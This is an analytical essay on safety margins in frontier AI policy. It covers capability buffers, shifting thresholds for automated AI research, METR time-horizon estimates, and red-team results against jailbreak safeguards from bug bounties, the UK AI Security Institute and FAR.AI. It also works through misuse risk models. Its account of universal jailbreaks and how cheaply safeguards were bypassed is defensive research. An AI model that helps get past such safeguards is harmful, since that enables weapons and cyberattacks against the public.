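A buffer is a safety margin set below a capability threshold so that the warning comes before the model is dangerous. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, set the buffer at a factor of six in effective compute. Tests were supposed to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer uses three times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

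Anthropic also planned to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so the buffer had to be larger than fourfold. With a sixfold buffer, a model that narrowly avoided the alarm in one round could be scaled up fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

It was hard to decide which test result should count as a warning, because testers would have to predict from the scores of today's model what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company saw little danger in this while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that it might need quantitative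 predictions later.

Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect that month, dropped the number. Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The company argued that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

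Aircraft engineers can check their safety factor of 1.5 by loading a wing, but AI developers can directly check a sixfold buffer only by building a model with six times the effective compute. The buffer is supposed to provide a warning before they build that model.

### From fixed levels to strong arguments

Anthropic's early policies defined AI Safety Levels, each with required controls. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's protections kept the risk acceptable.

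Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed both parts. Anthropic had found lists of controls too rigid, so for future capability levels it replaced them with a general standard that a developer should make a "strong argument" that a particular kind of harm will not become significantly more likely. It also separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, which it said it could not promise to do on its own.

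Anthropic argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. This is a serious argument about who should bear the burden of a safety margin. It might justify releasing a model that has crossed a threshold, even though the model would be no safer.

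Anthropic retained some commitments to delay that depend on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can contain the risk from such models, it will delay as needed to match them.

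The main product of the new policy is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report describes how a catastrophe could happen, the evidence about what the models can do, the protections in place and the remaining risk. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, and at least 200 employees see the full text.

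Nobody has defined how strong a "strong argument" must be. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

The company has since revised the policy four times. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

### OpenAI's levels and DeepMind's alerts

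The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two capability levels for each danger it tracked. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI needed safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up entirely new routes, and it needed safeguards even during development. The framework set no numerical buffer below either level, but OpenAI could apply safeguards before confirming that a model had reached one. In July 2025 it applied its High safeguards for biological and chemical dangers to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

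Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert threshold below each "critical capability level". The threshold is a test result suggesting that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, though it had not determined that the model was at the critical level. Alert thresholds serve the same purpose as Anthropic's sixfold buffer, but the margin they leave has no fixed size, so their usefulness depends on how well DeepMind can judge what the next model will be able to do.

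The three companies also set different thresholds for the danger of AI speeding up AI research. DeepMind's framework of February 2025 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its first critical level. Anthropic also settled on a doubling. One of OpenAI's criteria for Critical was a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that had tripled its pace would be well past DeepMind's and Anthropic's thresholds but well short of OpenAI's.

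### Task length as a measure of distance

METR has tried to measure AI capability on a scale that is meaningful beyond a single test. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

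An evaluator can compare this figure with the length of task that would be worrying. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June, it judged the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. Take two working weeks, or 80 hours, as the worrying length. Opus 4.6 would then be short of it by a factor of

80 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.7

The measurement behind this apparently comfortable margin is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and at the upper end the factor is only 1.2. However, the 12-hour figure requires success only half the time, so the distance to reliable automation is larger than that figure suggests.

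How long such a margin would last is also uncertain. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, and at that rate it would grow from 12 hours to 80 in nearly a year and a half. But Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours. If growth continued at that pace, the time horizon would reach 80 hours in under six months. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this much too conservative.

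The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so ratios may be a better guide for longer tasks. However, METR has far fewer very long tasks, and for many of them it has only guessed how long a person would need.

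By June, a shortage of hard enough tasks had weakened the argument that models were well below capability thresholds. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It based its judgement partly on recent trends and a little information from Anthropic. It also noted that the model still misread some complicated instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research.

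In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and ran only a few tests of its own. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A safety margin requires an upper limit on a model's ability, but an evaluator whose hardest tasks are too easy can establish only a lower limit.

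### Ruling out automated research

Anthropic had the same problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it said confidently ruling out this threshold for Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Most of its autonomy tests were saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. The company therefore relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

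METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several weaknesses in the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the chance could still have been 1% or 49%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%. Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. One never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but noted that people might feel less free in them than in a survey.

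METR also argued that the conclusion did not follow from the survey. AI might carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. This would not be full automation, but it could still speed up progress enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. That record of use is reassuring, but a developer cannot have such evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

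According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by August Anthropic thought a model that scored 85% on CoBench, an internal test, might be able to replace its research staff. CoBench is built from problems that had come up inside the company and that its staff had already solved, and the score is the share of them for which a model can find the root cause. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2 scored 62.8%.

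Model 2 was 22 points below the line, and a 35% improvement from better elicitation would close the gap. Its margin was more than a third smaller than Mythos 5's. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of ordinary progress. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a broad range of skills, which would explain the difference. Even so, estimates of how quickly the margin was shrinking would differ greatly depending on which measure was used.

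A model can also cross this threshold without replacing anyone, if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. In its public Risk Report for August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

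METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate was about 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the distribution of test-question difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers can check only part of the reasoning.

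With uncertainty this large, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra read METR's report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had said that its newest release, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed.

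### Is the threshold the danger or the warning?

In its August report, Anthropic had described the doubling as a possible early warning of much faster and more dangerous progress, in which effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year. On this view, the threshold is itself a kind of buffer because it sits below the dangerous rate.

The policy's own example allows a rough estimate of its size. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, two years of progress in one means growth of 9², or 81-fold. Growth of a thousandfold would take a little over three times the normal pace, since

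9^3.14 ≈ 1,000

The warning thus comes at twice the normal pace, and the danger begins at about three times the normal pace. METR said it would not have been surprised by a pace three times the earlier one. This suggests that the whole buffer may be no wider than the uncertainty in the measurement, though the comparison is loose because the ninefold figure is an illustration and METR worked from test scores and other evidence rather than effective compute.

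Critics have a further complaint, that developers redraw the lines as models approach them. Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed repeatedly:

| Date | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| February 2026 | For acceleration, two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
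| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it refers to AI abilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A doubling compared with both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI |

In the July change, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research while other factors slowed it down, so that the overall pace of progress stayed level. This would hold even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The company admits that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize".

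Anthropic has relaxed other thresholds as well. Its first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, did not justify stronger safeguards and would lead to further tests instead.

Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading developer will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects that a developer would act on an obviously dangerous model even if it had crossed no threshold. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them when a model is about to cross a threshold.

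NASA's engineers faced a similar temptation when turbine blades began to crack and someone proposed counting only a broken blade as a failure. Anthropic's motive is less clear. The July revision made the threshold harder to cross, but the company declared it crossed four months later, which it probably would not have done if the revision had been meant to prevent that.

Crossing the threshold does not in itself require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The policy calls for ambitious security projects, AI monitoring of all critical development work, and systematic tests of the models' alignment and safeguards. It also requires an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic based its announcement on models it has yet to build, so it is unclear whether any current model triggers that review.

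## Red-team margins for safeguards against misuse

Anthropic treats its strongest models as having crossed the lower weapons threshold, so the case for releasing them depends on their safeguards. Developers judge safeguards by how much effort a red team needs to get past them. The red-team margin is the amount by which that effort exceeds what developers expect from real attackers.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the dangerous requests in a field such as biological weapons, so anyone who has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

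Testers measure effort in hours of expert work, attempts, or money. An unclaimed prize gives a rough figure in money. If a company offers $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody collects, finding one probably takes more than $15,000 worth of a skilled person's time, provided enough skilled people tried.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's classifiers, separate AI programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of a prepared set of attacks, compared with 14% without them. Testing on a fixed list of attacks is a good way to compare two filters, but it doesn't measure the chance that a real attacker, who can change a failed attempt and try again, will eventually succeed. If each new attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, 60 attempts would give a 95% chance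 of at least one success.

### What a margin of five allows

Suppose a red team needs 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and the developer expects attackers to give up after 20. The red-team margin, as a ratio, is

100 ÷ 20 = 5

A factor of five would be generous for a steel beam. But 100 hours is an average, and some attackers will be lucky. If success is equally likely in every hour of work, an attacker as skilled as the red team has a chance of

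1 − e^(−20/100) ≈ 0.18

of succeeding within 20 hours. With ten such attackers working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. Most real attackers are less skilled than a professional red team, which lowers these figures, but there may be far more than ten of them.

Suppose one attacker posts a working jailbreak online. The next person might need six minutes to copy it, which would lower the ratio from 5 to 0.005. A published jailbreak weakens the safeguards against every attacker until the developer repairs them, whereas a steel bar that breaks doesn't weaken other bars made to the same drawing. The person who publishes the jailbreak may simply enjoy the challenge and have no interest in a weapon.

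FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, found in May 2026 that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). Anyone who knew of the jailbreak could defeat the new model's safeguards with almost no effort on the day of release.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic invited 405 people to a private bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They could earn up to $15,000 by getting a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six.

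The researchers estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total, with a central estimate of 4,720. Anthropic's web summary of the test, *Constitutional Classifiers*, lists 183 active participants, so the central estimate is about 26 hours each. The total therefore doesn't show how the safeguards would hold up against one person who worked on them for several months. The system that passed was also a prototype that refused many more requests than later versions, so customers never used it.

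A week-long public test followed in February 2025, with eight questions instead of ten. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

In January 2026 Anthropic published results for four versions of the safeguards. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, counted a breach as high-risk if it got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the unguarded detail, and as universal if it got all eight:

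| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Classifier that reads each answer together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

Against attackers who give up after 20 hours, the previous generation had a margin of only about 1.4. The second version had a margin of five, but that figure comes from a single jailbreak.

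The margin for the final version depends heavily on which hours the developer counts. Testers spent a total of about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk breach, which took its finder 30 hours. Dividing the total by 20 gives a margin of 87, while dividing the finder's time by 20 gives 1.5. The smaller figure is more cautious, since the fastest attacker can share the breach with others.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final version as the most robust they tested. It had one high-risk breach in 198,000 attempts, compared with about one in 53,000 for the previous generation. But the 95% upper bound on its breach rate is about one in 42,000, so it may be no better than the previous generation, though an improvement is more likely. The attempts were also far from independent, because testers build on what they learn.

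The final version is more convenient. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, whereas the 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who got past the safeguards this way would have a noticeably worse assistant, though a better jailbreak might reduce accuracy less.

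### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to defeat several companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in the second. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

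In the first case the experts used a weakness that was already public, while in the second they had to invent a new jailbreak. The fortyfold increase therefore partly reflects the extra time it takes to discover a weakness instead of looking one up. If somebody published the second jailbreak, the time to defeat that system might also fall to minutes.

The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Progress was uneven, as some recent systems fell to basic, widely available techniques and even the better ones were often well defended only against biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the institute's red team, gives figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

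The gap exists partly because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a strict filter inconveniences few legitimate users. But security professionals break into computer systems as part of their job. Anthropic says in its account of Fable 5's safeguards that legitimate hacking differs from harmful hacking in who is doing it and with what authorisation, which a filter usually can't tell from the request.

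More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. In one public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute thinks the amount of work a company puts into its defences matters most.

Those defences are weakest for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Users can cheaply undo the model's refusal training and switch off any filters around it, and the developer can't repair a copy on someone else's computer. A red-team margin measured on the developer's own service is therefore very weak evidence of how well such a model resists misuse.

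The institute's results in 2026 were similar. In February it introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours are a less reliable unit when a computer can do much of the searching. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

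### Prices and disputed failures

FAR.AI measures the effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it built tools that automatically combined known techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four frontier models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and calculated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find one.

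Defeating the safeguards on Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every field tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

To turn these prices into margins, a developer needs to know how much attackers would pay. If they would pay at most $1,000, the two stronger models have a margin of more than 14, and Grok 4.5 has one of about 0.06. If the attacker is a lone novice with nearly $30,000 to spend, the upper limit in the safety case described below, the lower bound of $14,000 is too low to establish a margin, though the true cost could be much higher.

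The test also left out adaptive attacks, in which someone studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI therefore regards the result as a minimum standard. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the test, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that made the model help with cyberattacks.

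People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran an outside bounty of more than 1,000 hours that produced no universal jailbreak, according to the technology site XOOMAR. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have found a jailbreak, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said it wasn't a real one. AI Frontiers writes that an alleged jailbreak limited to certain cyberattacks led the US government to shut off access to the model within days of its launch. A test that looks only for universal jailbreaks wouldn't count a narrow one like that as a failure.

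The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had made this complaint about Anthropic's first bounty. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues used a stricter definition because a novice building a weapon needs reliable help with most of the steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. This reasoning is fairly convincing for biological weapons but weaker for cyberattacks, where a good answer to a single question might do serious damage.

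### Turning effort into expected harm

A red-team margin doesn't show how much harm will get through. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use red-team results to estimate it. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, concerns a hypothetical developer and novices with less than $30,000. It works as follows:

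1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Red-team members try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each has fulfilled after a given amount of time.
3. The developer adds time for obstacles it tests separately, such as having to open a new account after a ban, and extends the results into a smooth curve.
4. Experts estimate how many people attempt such an attack each year, how long they are willing to work, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do.
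5. The developer combines these into an expected yearly harm and compares it with the harm expected if the model did not exist.

The expected harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The curve f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after t hours. Safeguards enter through p(t). If an attacker has to spend E extra hours getting past them, then

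p_guarded(t + E) = p_unguarded(t)

so the attacker gets just as far, but E hours later.

In a hypothetical example, ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people. Nine of them will work for 300 hours and one for 600. Getting past the safeguards takes 300 hours.

| | Chance of success, 300 hours | Chance of success, 600 hours | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0 | 0.5% | 5 |
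| Unguarded model | 1% | 4% | 130 |
| Guarded model | 0 | 1% | 10 |

The nine less patient attackers use up all their time on the safeguards. The tenth has 300 hours left and does as well as with an unguarded model. The guarded model therefore adds 5 expected deaths a year, compared with 125 for an unguarded one. The developer would release the guarded model only if 5 were below the developer's limit.

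All the remaining risk comes from the most patient attacker. If two of the ten were that patient, the guarded model would add 10 deaths a year instead of 5, with no change in the red team's result or the typical attacker's patience. Nobody has good data on how long would-be mass murderers persist. The red-team margin is now one input to a probability estimate, and several of the other inputs are expert guesses.

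Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious versions of them. For example, the model treats attempts as independent and their number as fixed, but a jailbreak that spreads online would help many attackers at once, and the publicity might encourage others to try.

Under the safety case, the developer prepares for a sudden failure of the safeguards by keeping the red team working after release and having it search social media and black markets for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is about to pass the limit, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

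Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that nobody fixed. The risk rose gradually because attackers still needed time to build a weapon, and in their example it passed the limit after three months. Fixing the jailbreak within a month would be fast enough in that case, but much too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open problem.

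### Weak red teams and fast repairs

If a red team finds nothing, the safeguards may be strong or the red team may be weak. Anthropic has some evidence that its red team was not weak, because its bounty participants found 13 high-risk breaches in the previous generation of classifiers. But experts outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, in which the participants had found none. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say that finding the jailbreaks took substantial effort and automated tools.

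Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a goal for the company's own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined. This is one of the measures planned for models past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic could check its progress by measuring what share of the jailbreaks reported by outsiders had already been found by its own staff. If the staff had found nearly all of them, the time they needed would be a more cautious basis for a margin. However, the experts who defeated the two-stage version also did better than the bounty participants, so a team could meet the goal and still miss jailbreaks that such experts would find.

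Real attackers outnumber the people who test a system before release and have more time, so developers keep testing after release. In May 2025 Anthropic moved its bounty participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4 and, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on public forums. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its independent contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Developers can use these programmes to lower their estimates of the margin before an attack forces them to, but only if the people who find jailbreaks report them for the prize rather than publish or sell them.

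Monitoring gives the developer another chance to catch misuse. Attackers who need weeks of help have to avoid detection throughout, and a red team's hours of work may not reflect that difficulty. In 2024, Anthropic planned safeguards that included slower, more thorough checks of past conversations and rapid retraining of the filters whenever a new jailbreak appeared. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse. Readers can't tell from the report how many operations went unnoticed.

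These defences work only on traffic for which the developer has switched them on. Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The margin that Anthropic had measured in thousands of hours of testing therefore did not apply to this traffic, though the danger was probably smaller than it would have been with the public, because the contractors were a smaller and better-known group.

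## Risk thresholds and models that estimate harm from AI

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer estimates how many deaths a guarded model will add each year and releases the model only if the estimate is below a limit, called a risk threshold. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give another example: the chance that cybercriminals use a model to do a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. When they wrote, no AI company appeared to have a clear limit of this kind.

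Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they apply directly to the harm people care about. A developer can also measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and hold them all to the same standard. With separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, a developer may tolerate far more harm from one than from the other without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

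The main drawback of risk thresholds is that somebody has to estimate the risk. There are few past incidents to count, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest countering this incentive by having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack.

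Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend an indirect approach, in which a company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how harm would come about, to work out what level of AI ability would exceed that risk, and sets its capability threshold at that level. Code writers derive partial safety factors from a target reliability index in much the same way. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions, but not to determine them until the estimates improve.

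### Attempts, success and damage

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to derive common minimum thresholds for several companies. A recent example showed why these might be needed. In April 2026 OpenAI put GPT-5.5 under its "High" safeguards. The model had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 trials. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered no action under the policy, though the company did restrict access to the model.

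For each kind of attack, they calculate the expected harm in a year:

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. The harm added by AI is the estimated harm with AI minus the estimated harm without it.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of fraud, and each success costs the victim $10 million. A new model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%:

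- without the model: 1,000 × 0.001 × $10 million = $10 million
- with the model: 1,000 × 0.003 × $10 million = $30 million

The model adds $20 million of expected harm a year.

If the number of attempts, the rise in the success rate and the damage could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be up to 27 times lower or higher than the estimate, or anywhere from about $740,000 to $540 million. The highest figure is 729 times the lowest, and a company with a limit of $100 million could not tell whether the model exceeded it.

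Independent errors would partly cancel. If each input is lognormally distributed, with a 90% interval from one-third of its central estimate to three times it, the combined 90% interval runs from about $3 million to $134 million, a 45-fold range. The average would be about $39 million, nearly twice the central estimate, because the true harm can be much further above that estimate than below it. A developer who is less certain of the inputs should therefore expect more harm, even if its best guesses stay the same.

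The errors are probably not independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so an analyst who underestimates one skill is likely to underestimate the other. If errors tend to go in the same direction, the 90% range in the example is between 45-fold and 729-fold.

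### The estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to strategic attacks on whole countries. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion. They then assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these would succeed:

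16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

For all ten kinds of attack, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

The researchers chose most of these inputs themselves. They call the inputs illustrative and warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation. They also adjusted the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, so these are not ten independent pieces of evidence. For attacks on large companies, they took a success rate of 60% from the simulated network. When they instead multiplied estimates for the individual steps of such an attack, they got 8.4%, about seven times lower, and they do not resolve the discrepancy.

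The total counts only harm from the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the existing attempts also reached the higher success rates in the six most common kinds of attack, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The total also leaves out defenders who use AI to find and repair weaknesses. If they prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

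A more serious difficulty is that the estimate depends only weakly on what the model can do. A model with GPT-5.5's success rate on the simulated network would add $55.9 billion, and one that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion. The difference is small because nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other attacks that require less skill. These figures would therefore be of little help to a company deciding where to set a capability threshold, which is the use Koessler and colleagues had in mind.

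For their lowest threshold, Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer add safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all, under fixed test conditions and with enough trials to rule out a success rate of zero. This threshold doesn't rely on the dollar figures, and they write that it would still hold if the estimates of harm changed.

The estimates do more to show how much depends on the way a company releases a model:

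| Who can use the model | Added harm a year | Range if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable files | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

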